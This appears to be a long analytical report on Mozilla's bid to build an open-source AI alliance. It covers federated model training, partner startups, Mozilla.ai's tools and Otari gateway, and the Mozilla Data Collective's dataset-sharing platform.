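Say the first hospital has 8,000 records, the second has 2,000, and a certain weight starts at 0.50. Training raises it to 0.60 at the first hospital and lowers it to 0.30 at the second. The server's new value is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.54, and both hospitals start the next round from there. A simple average would have lowered the weight to 0.45 instead of raising it. Counting by records gives each patient equal influence, but the smaller hospital may get a model that suits the larger one's patients better than its own.

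The same method can pool computing power even when nobody's data is private, which is its most important use for Mozilla's plan. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every small step. According to *Agora* (2026), this requires very fast connections, identical chips and a stable set of machines under one owner. Even then, chips fail often. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

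*Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024) describes a training system built on Flower. It reports that links inside a data centre typically carry 100 to 400 gigabits per second, while those between regions carry 0.8 to 40. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it once over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 11 seconds, which is far too slow to do after every training step but practical after every 500. Photon's sites trained for up to 512 steps between exchanges, and if one site dropped out, the others could continue.

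### What developers have trained this way

Flower's first language model trained by this method had 1.3 billion parameters. According to *Introducing FlowerLLM* (Lane, Sani and Iacob, 2024), that was more than three times the previous record, set by Google DeepMind.

Later that year, Sani and colleagues, several of whom worked at Flower, used Photon to train a larger model, with 7 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, split evenly between Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra in India, and a server in England combined the results. They measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. The federated model scored 13.8, and a model they trained in the ordinary way scored 16.6. The federated models also scored better at 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters, but by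 a smaller margin.

This is a good result, but it doesn't mean that federated training is better in general. Photon used small batches of text and a high learning rate, settings that made ordinary training break down, so the two models differed in more than their chips' locations. The run was also short. If all 32 chips worked throughout the 96 hours that Sani and colleagues report in their timing test, it used about 3,000 chip-hours, which is very little for a model of this size.

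In April 2025 Flower and Vana, a startup that helps people pool their personal data, were working on Collective-1, a model that its users would own. The first version had 7 billion parameters, and Flower planned one with 30 billion and another with nearly 100 billion within the year, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site. It is unclear whether either of the larger models appeared.

Other groups have since trained much bigger models over the internet with related methods. The largest as of March 2026 was Covenant-72B, which has no known connection to Mozilla. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with earlier attempts and with models trained in data centres. One of the tests is MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

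| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Tokens of training text | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% |

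Covenant-72B is a large improvement, and it matched Llama 2 with about half the training text. But Llama 2 came out in 2023. Lizzy, Flower's own 2026 model, has a tenth as many parameters as Covenant-72B and scores 67.9% on MMLU, although Flower may have run the test differently.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that the largest models trained over the internet, including Consilience, were trained with about a thousandth of the computing used for leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B took about 1.7 times as much computing as Consilience, based on a common estimate that multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, so it barely narrows the gap.

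### What limits federated training

Communication has become a smaller problem. Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates over connections not much faster than a good home line. They did this by compressing the updates by a factor of more than 146. In each round, a participant sent only the largest changes and kept the rest to add to a later update. INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, had needed more than eight minutes for each exchange.

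**Memory requirements** exclude most volunteers. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) points out that every site in Photon and similar systems must hold the whole model, and so needs expensive chips with a lot of memory. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 1,150 for one the size of Covenant-72B. That is presumably why each Covenant-72B participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Only about 17 participants contributed to a typical round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The paper proposes having each site train only part of a model, and reports using this method to train a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 cheaper chips. If it works for larger models, many more people could take part.

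Federated training doesn't reduce the total computing a model needs. In Photon's timing test, the federated 7-billion-parameter model took 95.6 hours to reach the quality that an ordinary one reached in 147.9. Almost all the federated time was spent computing, while the ordinary model computed for only 50.7 hours and spent the rest waiting for a 10-gigabit connection. In a data centre with fast links, the ordinary model would have waited much less and probably finished first. Federated training therefore suits people whose chips are far apart, but in this test it needed nearly twice as much computing. Mozilla's allies could use it to combine the computing power they have, but they would still need enough in total.

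**Uneven data** across sites can pull a model in different directions during training. Sani and colleagues tested this by giving some sites academic papers and others Wikipedia, web pages or old books. When every site took part in every round, the model learned about as smoothly as it did with evenly mixed text, though adding more sites sped it up less. When only a quarter or half of the sites took part at a time, the model's quality varied more from round to round. Boutros (2026) warns in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that federated learning can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy. A hospital should therefore test the finished model on its own patients' data before using it.

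**Leakage** is the main privacy risk. *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), explains that keeping the raw data in place reduces this risk. But the updates depend on the data, and researchers have shown that an attacker who sees an update can sometimes reconstruct text or images from that data.

Photon supports two defences. With secure aggregation, the sites hide their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the total. In the earlier example, the first hospital's share of the average is 0.48 and the second's is 0.06. If they secretly agree on the number 7, the first can send 7.48 and the second −6.94. The server still gets 0.54 but can't recover either hospital's share. With only two hospitals, each can find the other's share by subtracting its own from the result, so this defence works better with many sites. Sites can also add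 noise to their updates before sending them, which protects individuals better but usually makes the model less accurate.

Another difficulty for Mozilla is that the largest companies can use these methods too. Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, one of the best-known ways to train models with little communication between machines. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) introduced a new version for training across distant data centres. Google has many data centres to connect, so it may gain more from this research than a group of universities would.

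### Lizzy and Endeavor

Flower now also sells and releases its own models. In April 2026 it published Lizzy 7B, a model for British use, with open weights under a licence that allows commercial use. Flower Labs' *Lizzy-7B* (2026) compares it with two European models of similar size, EuroLLM 9B and Apertus 8B. Lizzy scored 77.9% on a mathematics test where the others scored 31.3% and 22.4%. But it came last on a multiple-choice quiz about Britain, although it did better when the questions required reasoning. Flower's table leaves out the Chinese models that are probably Lizzy's strongest competition at this size.

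Flower says its training started with a broad collection of public text, but it also thanks the Allen Institute's OLMo team for work "on which we have built". Lizzy's published dimensions, such as its number of layers and vocabulary size, appear to match those of OLMo 3 7B. So Flower may have started from OLMo's weights rather than from scratch.

Endeavor, which Flower launched on 1 September, is much more ambitious. Flower Labs (2026) presents it as a rival to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic that a customer can run on its own servers. Flower has since released version 1.1, which can also interpret images. Flower Labs' *Endeavor* gives these results:

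| Test | Endeavor 1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 94.4 | 94.1 | 92.6 | 93.5 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 99.9 | 95.1 | 97.0 | 96.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 94.5 | 95.9 | 91.7 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.7 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81.1 | 83.0 | 81.2 | 81.6 |

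These scores are impressive for a company that has raised so little, but they don't show that Endeavor is as good as its rivals at real work. All the models score so highly on most of these tests that the results barely distinguish them. Flower took the other companies' scores from reports that used different settings, and it calls the comparison "indicative". OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

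Flower could do this cheaply because it built Endeavor on other developers' models, which it identifies only as "leading open-weight models". It then trained Endeavor further and added knowledge from Lizzy. Flower doesn't say that it trained Endeavor across separate sites, so the model's success isn't evidence that federated training works.

Endeavor isn't an open-weight model either. Customers must ask for access and use it under licence, and Flower distributes the weights privately. A bank that runs Endeavor on its own servers still avoids some of the usual risks of renting, because it decides when to upgrade and can keep its data there. Lane told the Times that Europe shouldn't have to "rent its intelligence indefinitely" from a few American companies. But outsiders can't freely study Endeavor or build on it, as Flower did with the models underneath it. If the developers of those models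 stopped releasing weights, Flower would find it much harder to make the next version.

Endeavor does use one idea from Flower's earlier work. Some customers have agreed to contribute real tasks to a test called FlowerBench. The tasks run inside each customer's systems, and Flower receives only cleaned-up results, which it uses to improve the model. This lets Flower learn from confidential work that public tests would never include.

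### Nous Research

Nous Research, an American laboratory, trains some models from scratch and adapts others. It began Consilience, the 40-billion-parameter model in the earlier table, to demonstrate training over the internet. Its method shares a compressed update after every step, whereas Photon does so only after hundreds of steps. Lidin and colleagues found that Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU, but they tested a version from the first run while the project was still under way.

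Nous has had better results with other companies' weights. The largest version of Hermes 4, from August 2025, builds on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In Nous's own tests, it solved 96.3% of MATH-500, a set of competition-style math problems. Nous also trained Hermes to refuse fewer requests than most commercial models do, which appeals to people who find those models too cautious but also makes misuse easier.

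Nanabhay praises Nous for "working obsessively" on open-source AI. Nous's largest investor, Paradigm, is best known for backing cryptocurrency companies, and the network Nous built to train Consilience uses a blockchain to coordinate participants.

Nous also makes Hermes Agent, a program that carries out tasks with whatever model the user chooses. Flower Labs' *Lizzy 7B GGUF*, the Hugging Face page for Lizzy's compressed versions, includes instructions for running Lizzy in Hermes Agent. A user can therefore download Flower's model from Hugging Face and run it in Nous's agent on a single computer, without paying any of the three companies. This is a small example of the rebel alliance, though the companies might well have done it without Mozilla.

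### Lelapa AI

Lelapa AI, a South African company, released InkubaLM in August 2024. It trained this small model from scratch because large ones often handle African languages badly. InkubaLM has 0.4 billion parameters and covers Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiZulu and isiXhosa, as well as English and French. Lelapa trained it on 2.4 billion tokens (Covenant-72B used more than 400 times as many), partly because some of these languages have little text available.

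In Lelapa's tests, InkubaLM beat many larger models at judging whether text was positive or negative. It roughly matched some of them at translating and answering questions. A model this small can run on cheap hardware, but it can't write software or hold a long conversation as well as Claude. Lelapa's paid services focus on similarly practical jobs, such as turning speech into text.

Lelapa published InkubaLM's weights for non-commercial use only. That fits its protective approach to language data, but it means the model doesn't meet the usual definition of open source. Mozilla Ventures, Atlantica Ventures and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, were among the investors in Lelapa's 2023 round. The round totalled $2.5 million, small enough that a cheque of Mozilla's size could make a real difference.

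### Oumi and Adaption

Oumi and Adaption make it easier to change a model someone else has trained. The usual method is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on examples of a particular task. A bank might use a few thousand good answers to mortgage questions. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than training from scratch, but the developer has to choose the examples and settings, test the result and often repeat the process several times.

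Oumi, which former Google and Apple engineers launched in January 2025, publishes open-source software for every stage of building a model, from preparing data to training, testing and putting the model to use. It also provides "recipes", files that record the settings of a training run so that other people can repeat or change it, which open weights alone don't let them do. Oumi's software can also train models from scratch, but few of its users could afford to do so at a large scale.

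Oumi used its own tools to make HallOumi, which checks whether a source document supports each claim in an AI-written answer. HallOumi is built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In Oumi's 2025 tests, it did this better than much larger models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are now old, but the result shows that a small, specialised model can compete with larger ones on a narrow task.

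Sara Hooker, who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, founded Adaption with Sudip Roy. In May 2026 the company introduced AutoScientist, which helps models learn specific skills quickly through automated fine-tuning, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mozilla Ventures. Mozilla Ventures described its investment as a bet against "brute-force AI", the practice of improving models mainly by making them bigger.

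It is too early to tell how well AutoScientist works outside Adaption's own tests. If it works well, a company without AI specialists could adapt an open model to its needs, which would remove one reason to pay for a closed one. But OpenAI and Anthropic can automate their research too, and they have far more computing power.

### Union.ai and Jozu

Developers who have a suitable model still need to run it reliably. Union.ai sells a managed version of Flyte, a program that the ride-hailing company Lyft created to organise complicated computing jobs. A developer breaks a job into steps, such as loading data, fine-tuning a model and testing it. Flyte then finds a suitable machine for each step, saves the results and retries any step that fails. Without such a program, a fault ten hours into a job can force the developer to start again.

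Mozilla Ventures said it invested in Union.ai because AI systems that look stable in testing often slow down or break when real customers arrive. It argues that the software for handling this should be open. A company can run Flyte itself without paying Union.ai, so it has an alternative if the price goes up.

Jozu, a Canadian company, works on the step between building a model and running it. An AI application usually consists of weights, data, code and settings, which different teams may keep in different places. Jozu's open-source program, KitOps, puts them in one package with a version number. If an update makes a bank's agent worse, the bank can go back to the previous package and know that all the parts match. Many companies already store their software in containers, and KitOps uses the same format, so they don't need a separate system for AI.

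Both products work with open and closed models, but they are more useful to people who run their own models, since OpenAI and Anthropic do most of this work for their customers. Neither product supplies chips, so a bank that used Flyte and KitOps to run an open model would still have to buy hardware or rent it, quite possibly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. But it could move its packages to a cheaper provider, which it can't do with Claude's weights.

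## Mozilla.ai and its developer tools

Mozilla.ai makes software that lets developers use many AI models without rewriting their applications for each one. Mozilla owns the whole company, so it can decide what Mozilla.ai builds, which it can't do with the startups in its venture fund. Mozilla says in its strategy that it wants Mozilla.ai to become a "focal point" of open-source AI. Mozilla.ai is a long way from that, and its main product, Otari, dates only from spring 2026.

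### From research lab to software business

Mozilla launched Mozilla.ai in March 2023 with a commitment of $30 million (Mozilla, 2023), about 2% of the group's net assets at the end of 2024. The company first planned to build tools to make generative AI and recommendation systems safer and more transparent, according to Silicon Republic's *Mozilla launches $30m start-up to build trustworthy AI* (2023). Its first head, Moez Draief, had taught at Imperial College and the London School of Economics and worked at Capgemini and Huawei. BigDATAwire's *Mozilla AI launches with 30M to build trustworthy AI* (2023) names two other board members, Harvard business professor Karim Lakhani and Credo AI founder Navrina Singh.

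In January 2024, Mozilla (2024) still described Mozilla.ai as a laboratory developing "trustworthy and open-source AI models". Mozilla.ai has since dropped the idea of developing models and concentrates on tools for using other developers' models.

John Dickerson took over Mozilla.ai in March 2025 to turn the laboratory into a business. He had been a tenured professor at the University of Maryland and had co-founded ArthurAI, a company that monitors AI systems and had raised $55 million. He told SiliconANGLE that he wanted revenue and outside investors so Mozilla.ai wouldn't depend only on Mozilla (*Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability*, 2025). He planned to raise a Series A in early 2026.

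That round doesn't seem to have happened. VCBacked's *Mozilla.ai* (2023), an investor database entry, still listed $30 million in total funding in August 2026, though such databases often miss deals. If the original $30 million had to last until now, Mozilla.ai could have spent only about $8 million a year, enough for perhaps 40 people at $200,000 each. Mozilla has probably added money, since it said in January that it would invest more in the company in 2026.

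Mozilla.ai doesn't appear to publish its revenue or staff size. AI Engineer's *Mozilla.ai*, a conference profile from August 2026, describes a team in more than six countries and a business still "working toward product-market fit", meaning it hasn't yet found a product that enough customers want to pay for.

### The free tools

| Tool | What developers use it for |
|---|---|
| any-llm | Sending requests to many companies' models through one programming interface |
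| any-agent | Running the same agent in different agent frameworks and comparing the results |
| any-guardrail | Adding safety checks from different suppliers |
| mcpd | Managing the connections between agents and outside software or data |
| llamafile | Running a language model from a single file |
| encoderfile | Running small models, such as text classifiers, from a single file |

Each AI company has its own programming interface, the set of commands that applications use to access its models. An application written for OpenAI's interface may need changes before it can use another company's model. With any-llm, the developer writes the code once and switches models by changing a short piece of text, such as "openai:gpt-4o", that names the company and model.

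The tool any-agent applies the same idea to frameworks, the ready-made code developers use to build agents. It supports seven of them, including Google's and OpenAI's. Another tool, any-guardrail, checks for harmful content, personal data, made-up answers, off-topic questions and attempts to slip malicious instructions into a prompt, according to *Mozilla.ai Docs*. Some of these checks are commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so a developer could run an open model and still pay a big company for the safety check.

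Mozilla.ai now also maintains llamafile, which Mozilla's strategy still listed in mid-2025 among the outside projects Mozilla had supported. A llamafile contains a model's weights and the program that runs them, so a user can download one file and start it without installing anything else. The model then works offline, and no company sees the prompts.

Memory limits what an ordinary computer can run this way. A model with 27 billion parameters normally needs 54 gigabytes, but version 0.10.5 of llamafile can run a compressed model of that size, Ternary Bonsai, in 6 gigabytes, according to *How to plug an open-weight model into your coding agent* on Mozilla.ai's blog. "Ternary" means that each weight can take only one of three values, which needs less than two bits. Such heavy compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Mozilla.ai's tests found that llamafile and its rivals Ollama and LM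 Studio perform similarly because they share the same core program, so llamafile's advantage is mainly convenience.

### Octonous, the hosted agent platform

Octonous is for office workers as well as developers. A user describes a task in plain language and connects the applications it involves, and an agent carries it out. The user can review each action before it runs and can schedule tasks to repeat. Mozilla.ai's staff use it to turn feedback on Slack, a workplace chat service, into entries in their bug tracker.

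Octonous is almost certainly the commercial product that Dickerson planned for October 2025. He said then that it would use Mozilla.ai's open-source components but wouldn't itself be open source. Mozilla's January report promised a hosted agent platform "optimized for building on open source AI", and Octonous partly fits that description, since users can choose which model it runs on. But by November 2026, Mozilla.ai was featuring Otari most prominently on its home page.

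### How a request passes through Otari

Otari is a gateway, a program that stands between a company's applications and the AI models they use. Every request goes through it, so the company can set rules and keep records in one place. Mozilla.ai gives away the code under the Apache 2.0 licence and also runs a hosted version, otari.ai.

Dickerson (2026) argues in *The Control Layer* that companies need this because most now use dozens of models and learn what they cost only when the invoice arrives. He writes that a feature that costs $200 a month in testing can cost $20,000 once customers use it.

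Suppose the Irish bank puts its customer-service agent behind Otari, and a customer asks whether she can repay her mortgage early. SourcePulse's *otari by mozilla-ai* gives the order of the main steps:

1. The agent sends the question to Otari with a virtual key. This key identifies the agent but works only with Otari, so a thief who stole it wouldn't get the bank's passwords for OpenAI or Anthropic.
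2. Otari checks the key and the agent's remaining budget. If the agent has reached its limit, Otari refuses the request.
3. Otari applies the bank's rules. The bank has put Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model, first because it is cheap, and Claude second.
4. Otari finds the bank's credentials for the company running Mistral's model and forwards the question. It can reach more than 40 such providers.
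5. The provider is overloaded and returns an error, so Otari sends the question to Claude instead.
6. Otari passes Claude's answer to the agent and records the model, the number of tokens, the cost and the earlier error.

In this example the bank's staff chose the order, but some gateways can choose for them. One from Merge, a rival, can pick the cheapest model it rates as likely to handle each request. Mozilla.ai launched Otari with only a simple fallback system, and *Own your AI Stack*, one of its product pages, lists automatic choice of the best model as "coming soon".

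A gateway also needs rules for when to retry a failed request. In Merge's *Deterministic strategies*, the gateway sends the request to the next supplier after an outage, overload or billing problem, but stops if the request itself is faulty, because it would probably fail everywhere. A wrong answer doesn't trigger a retry, so the bank would still need separate tests or monitoring to catch one.

Privacy depends on who runs the gateway. Mozilla.ai writes that "prompts and responses never reach Otari servers", which is plausible when a customer runs the software itself. The hosted version must receive a prompt to forward it, so the bank would have to either trust Mozilla.ai with its customers' questions or run its own copy.

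Otari is also new, and its central functions have had faults. *What Devs Wilding Hackathon taught us about Otari* (Rein, 2026), Mozilla.ai's report on a two-week programming contest that ended in November, lists several that participants helped to fix. When an agent used tools several times in one request, Otari billed only the last step. A single request could exceed the spending limit, and Otari let requests through when a safety check was inconclusive. A bank relying on those controls would have had less protection than it thought.

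### What a company can save

The saving from moving some requests to a cheaper model is:

saving as a share of the bill = share of requests moved × (1 − open model's price ÷ closed model's price)

Mozilla.ai's product page, *Any model. One gateway. Your rules*, has a sample activity report that can stand in for real prices. In it, 418 requests to a Claude model cost $5.06, or about 1.21 cents each, and 1,204 requests to Mistral Large 4 cost $4.82, or 0.40 cents each. These are illustrative figures in an advertisement, not list prices, and the requests may differ in length. For a bank that sends 100,000 requests a month, they give:

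| Share moved from Claude to Mistral | Monthly bill | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,210 | – |
| 30% | $967 | $243 (20%) |
| 60% | $724 | $486 (40%) |
| 90% | $481 | $729 (60%) |

Otari's charges reduce the saving slightly. According to the product's home page, *Otari by Mozilla AI*, hosted customers pay a 4.5% fee when they add money to their accounts, then the provider's list price for each token. In the 60% case, the fee would be about $33, which would cut the saving to 37%. Customers who bring their own accounts with AI companies don't pay the fee, and those who run the gateway themselves pay only for the server.

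If the bank sent each request to Mistral, the cheaper model, and repeated the failed ones with Claude, it would save money as long as fewer than two-thirds of the requests needed repeating. But somebody would have to notice the failures, and one wrong answer about a mortgage could cost the bank more than it saves in a month.

### Adoption

Otari has few users compared with LiteLLM, the best-known open-source gateway. Developers on GitHub, where both projects publish their code, can star a project, which is roughly a public bookmark. OpenAlternative's *Otari*, a software directory entry from early December 2026, shows 1,068 stars, 203 of them from the previous 30 days. OpenAlternative's *LiteLLM* shows about 60,000. Stars are a poor count of users, and Otari is only eight months old, but a 56-fold difference is too large for those two facts to explain.

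The Otari contest attracted 252 registrations and 98 finished projects, and participants reported 165 issues. Rein singles out Offramp, which examines an application's traffic, identifies requests that an open-weight model could handle and writes the Otari rules to send them to one. Mozilla hopes developers will make this kind of switch. But contest entrants aren't customers, and Mozilla.ai doesn't seem to have named any large company that pays for Otari.

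LiteLLM already offers most of the same functions, including virtual keys, budgets, fallbacks and cost tracking, for more than 100 models. OpenRouter is the main hosted alternative, and Cloudflare and Vercel also sell gateways. Microsoft is building routing into its programming tools. *Routing and Failover for Microsoft.Extensions.AI* (Yue, 2026) introduced experimental components that route requests between models and switch when one fails. Routing is therefore becoming an ordinary feature that developers expect for free.

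Otari stands out more for its tools for open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic supply web search and code execution with their models. A developer who switches to an open-weight model often loses these tools and gets only what Mozilla.ai's launch post, *Otari*, calls "a chat endpoint". Otari runs these tools on the gateway and makes them available to any model that can call them.

Mozilla wants at least three of its organisations to each earn more than $25 million a year from outside sources by 2028. One, presumably the Corporation, already did in 2025, and Mozilla.ai is an obvious candidate to be another. It couldn't earn that much from its 4.5% fee alone, because customers would have to spend about $556 million a year through Otari. Business contracts and its new monthly subscriptions for programmers are more promising.

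### Do open models lose because they are harder to use?

Mozilla wrote in January that open-source AI is increasingly "just as good as closed options" but harder for developers to use. Dickerson makes a more careful case in the conference talk *Do the Boring Stuff to Make Open Source AI Win*, where he says he wants open models to become the easy default for the "99% of AI use cases" that don't need the newest and largest model.

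The missing tools support this argument, because a programmer whose agent can no longer search the web or run code will find it worse at the job, even if the underlying model is just as capable. Some of the apparent difference in quality comes from the software around the model, which Otari can supply.

LiteLLM's popularity is evidence that awkward interfaces aren't the main obstacle to using open models. Tens of thousands of developers know of this free program, which makes an open model as easy to call as a closed one, so its spread should already have removed much of the difficulty. Mozilla.ai also concedes in its marketing that ease of use isn't everything, since it promises only that open-weight models with the right tools will come "close to" the leading ones. And a gateway does little about managers' preference for famous suppliers, the obstacle the founders in Barcelona described.

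Dickerson's 99% is also a share of uses, not of spending. In the sample activity report, which uses invented numbers, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models handle 22% of the requests but account for 58% of the cost. The pattern is realistic because companies tend to save expensive models for their hardest work. Open models could therefore handle most requests while most of the revenue still goes to the companies Mozilla wants to challenge.

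Mozilla.ai could test its premise better than almost anyone, because Otari's hosted customers use the same interface and tools for open and closed models. If most of their traffic still went to closed models, difficulty of use could hardly be the main reason customers choose them. Mozilla.ai doesn't appear to have published these traffic figures. For now, the premise seems right for routine work but too simple to explain the whole market.

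### Easier to leave and easier to reach

A company will usually change models if it expects to save more than the change costs. Suppose the bank could save $486 a month by moving 60% of its requests, but an engineer would need ten days, at $1,000 a day, to rewrite its application. The move would take almost 21 months to pay for itself. If a gateway cut the work to one day, the move would pay for itself in about two months. Even a bank that stayed with Claude might benefit, because Anthropic has more reason to keep prices down when customers can leave cheaply.

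After changing the model's name, the bank would still have to adjust its prompts and rerun its tests. Mozilla.ai also warns on its blog that the leading models are becoming more closely tied to their owners' systems for storing memory and running tasks. If the bank kept its agent's memory in Anthropic's system, the gateway couldn't move that memory to Mistral.

The same gateway also makes closed models easier to use. A developer who began with an open model can try Claude or GPT through one hosted account, without signing up with either company. If an open model's provider fails, fallback may send the request to a closed model, as it did for the bank. The first example on Otari's home page shows how to connect Claude Code to an Anthropic model.

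This is a sensible way to attract customers, because many programmers already use Claude Code. But Otari makes switching easier in both directions, and which way customers switch depends on price and quality. They can leave Otari itself almost as easily, since it accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats and anyone can run the code. That protects them from being locked in to Mozilla.ai, but it also limits what the company can charge.

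Mozilla.ai calls itself independent because it has "no models or platforms to sell". It doesn't develop its own models, but it does sell access to other developers' models through a hosted platform. It takes the same 4.5% whether a customer's money goes to Anthropic or to the provider of an open model. Its subscriptions cover only open-weight models, which gives it more reason to favour them. The four models shown with the subscriptions on Otari's home page, GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, all come from Chinese companies, so this part of the business is exposed if China stops releasing its models, a threat named in Mozilla's strategy.

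## The Mozilla Data Collective, grants and fellowships

Mozilla's charitable work on AI is small compared with its products. The largest sum it has announced for this work is up to $10 million, which the Mozilla Foundation has promised to the Mozilla Data Collective, a Mozilla company whose platform lets communities share or sell datasets. The Foundation's programme for outside projects on AI and democracy is worth $1 million over two years.

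### Common Voice

The Data Collective grew out of Common Voice, which Mozilla started in 2017 to collect recordings for speech software. Volunteers read sentences aloud in their own language, and other volunteers check the recordings. A newer part of the project collects unscripted answers to questions.

By December 2025, Common Voice had 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages, according to Common Voice's *Release live* (2025). Volunteers had validated about two-thirds of it. Version 26 added 598 hours and four languages, including Khmer and Afaan Oromo, according to a later Common Voice post, also titled *Release live*.

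The amount of recorded speech in a language depends on how many volunteers it attracts, not on the size of its market. Pashto speakers ran a recording campaign in 2025, and by April 2026 the Mozilla Data Collective's home page listed 98 gigabytes of files for Pashto and 88 for English. Developers have used Common Voice to detect fake audio, translate conversations between doctors and patients, and build a chatbot that explains land rights to women in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Redefines How AI Data Is Created, Shared* (2025).

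Mozilla releases the main Common Voice recordings under CC0, which waives copyright, so OpenAI can train on them without paying anyone or disclosing it. As generative AI spread, some communities began to ask who benefits when a few secretive companies absorb open data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026). Some preferred full openness, but others wanted payment or a say in how developers used their recordings. Mozilla built the Data Collective to let communities choose among these options.

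Common Voice has also become slightly harder to get. Since October 2025, developers have had to create a Data Collective account and accept its terms before downloading the recordings, according to a Mozilla Foundation notice on Hugging Face.

### How a community shares or sells a dataset

Suppose an association in Cameroon has 50 hours of recorded stories in Mada, a local language, and wants companies to pay $10,000 to use them. Under the terms for data providers published by Mozilla Data Collective (2025) and the features added since, the process would work roughly like this:

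1. The association opens an account and fills in a datasheet that describes the recordings and their intended uses. It must confirm that it has the necessary rights and that the speakers gave any consent the law requires. Staff review the association and its data, and personal data needs written approval.
2. It decides where to keep the files. If it uses Mozilla's servers, it still owns the data but gives Mozilla an exclusive right to host it, unless it opts out.
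3. It chooses an existing licence or writes its own. It could, for example, let African universities use the recordings free, charge companies and exclude the largest ones.
4. It can require everyone who wants the recordings to apply and explain their purpose. Nobody can download the files until the association approves the request.
5. A company that accepts the licence pays $10,500. The association receives the full $10,000, and the Data Collective keeps a 5% fee of $500.

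Exclusive hosting is an odd default for an organisation that objects to lock-in. An association that overlooked the non-exclusive option might be unable to put the same files on Hugging Face, where many more developers would find them.

The full price goes to the organisation that uploads the data, so the people who told the stories get a share only if it gives them one. The terms require the organisation to have treated contributors fairly but set no minimum payment. Some early sellers are established businesses rather than community groups. Pangeanic (2026), a language technology company, writes that it joined TAUS, Karya and other providers when paid datasets opened to verified organisations on 30 July 2026. Its first datasets weren't ready by then.

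### Whether communities can enforce their terms

In November 2025 EM Lewis-Jong, the Data Collective's founder, acknowledged that ways to enforce custom licence terms didn't yet exist, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). The provider terms leave enforcement to the data's owner. If a company broke the Mada licence, the Data Collective could close its account, but the association itself would have to pursue the company.

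The platform has since added access requests, and its staff are developing automated checks. Lewis-Jong said in September 2026 that the company also had lawyers in several countries and a process for removing data, but that none of this ruled out bad actors (Cullen, 2026, *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*). Mozilla's list of safeguards also includes watermarks and user-specific tags, which could help trace a leaked copy to the person who downloaded it.

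These measures work better against people who copy files than against people who train models on them. A company could train a closed model on the Mada recordings without republishing them, and outsiders couldn't inspect its training data. The EU AI Act helps a little because it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material. But a summary may not name a small dataset, and the association would still need money to sue.

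### Who owns the Data Collective and who pays for it

Mozilla set up the Data Collective as a British company on 2 April 2026, according to TMI's *Mozilla sets up UK data firm*. Mozilla calls it a "mission-locked" social enterprise, meaning its governance rules commit it to its public purpose. A British social enterprise can take different legal forms, such as a community interest company, whose payments to investors are limited by law, or an ordinary company with a mission written into its constitution. Mozilla doesn't appear to have said which form it chose.

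The company isn't independent of Mozilla. It was a subsidiary of Mozilla.org in September, according to *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026). Mozilla lists the company's three directors as Lewis-Jong; Amy Keating, Mozilla's chief operating officer; and Nabiha Syed, the Foundation's executive director.

By May the Foundation had paid over $5 million of its promised $10 million, according to Mozilla Foundation (2026). On 18 September Mozilla Data Collective (2026) announced that it had raised $5 million, was offering datasets in more than 450 languages and had passed its target for annualised revenue.

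It is unclear who provided the $5 million. It may have come from Mozilla, because the sum matches the half of the Foundation's commitment that was still unpaid in May. Lewis-Jong told SiliconANGLE that the company had to meet mission targets at set stages to survive, which would fit a second payment from its parent. The money could also have come from an outside investor, though probably not one with control, because Pollard still described the company as a Mozilla subsidiary three days later.

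The Data Collective doesn't seem to have published a revenue figure either. Annualised revenue usually means a recent month's income multiplied by 12, so it can look high after one good month. Paid datasets had been available for only seven weeks, and the company would need $40 million of sales a year to earn $2 million from its 5% fee alone. Much of its revenue may therefore come from other work, such as finding or creating datasets that customers ask for. Lewis-Jong told Cullen that the company had turned down paid work that would have broken its rules on how to treat data workers.

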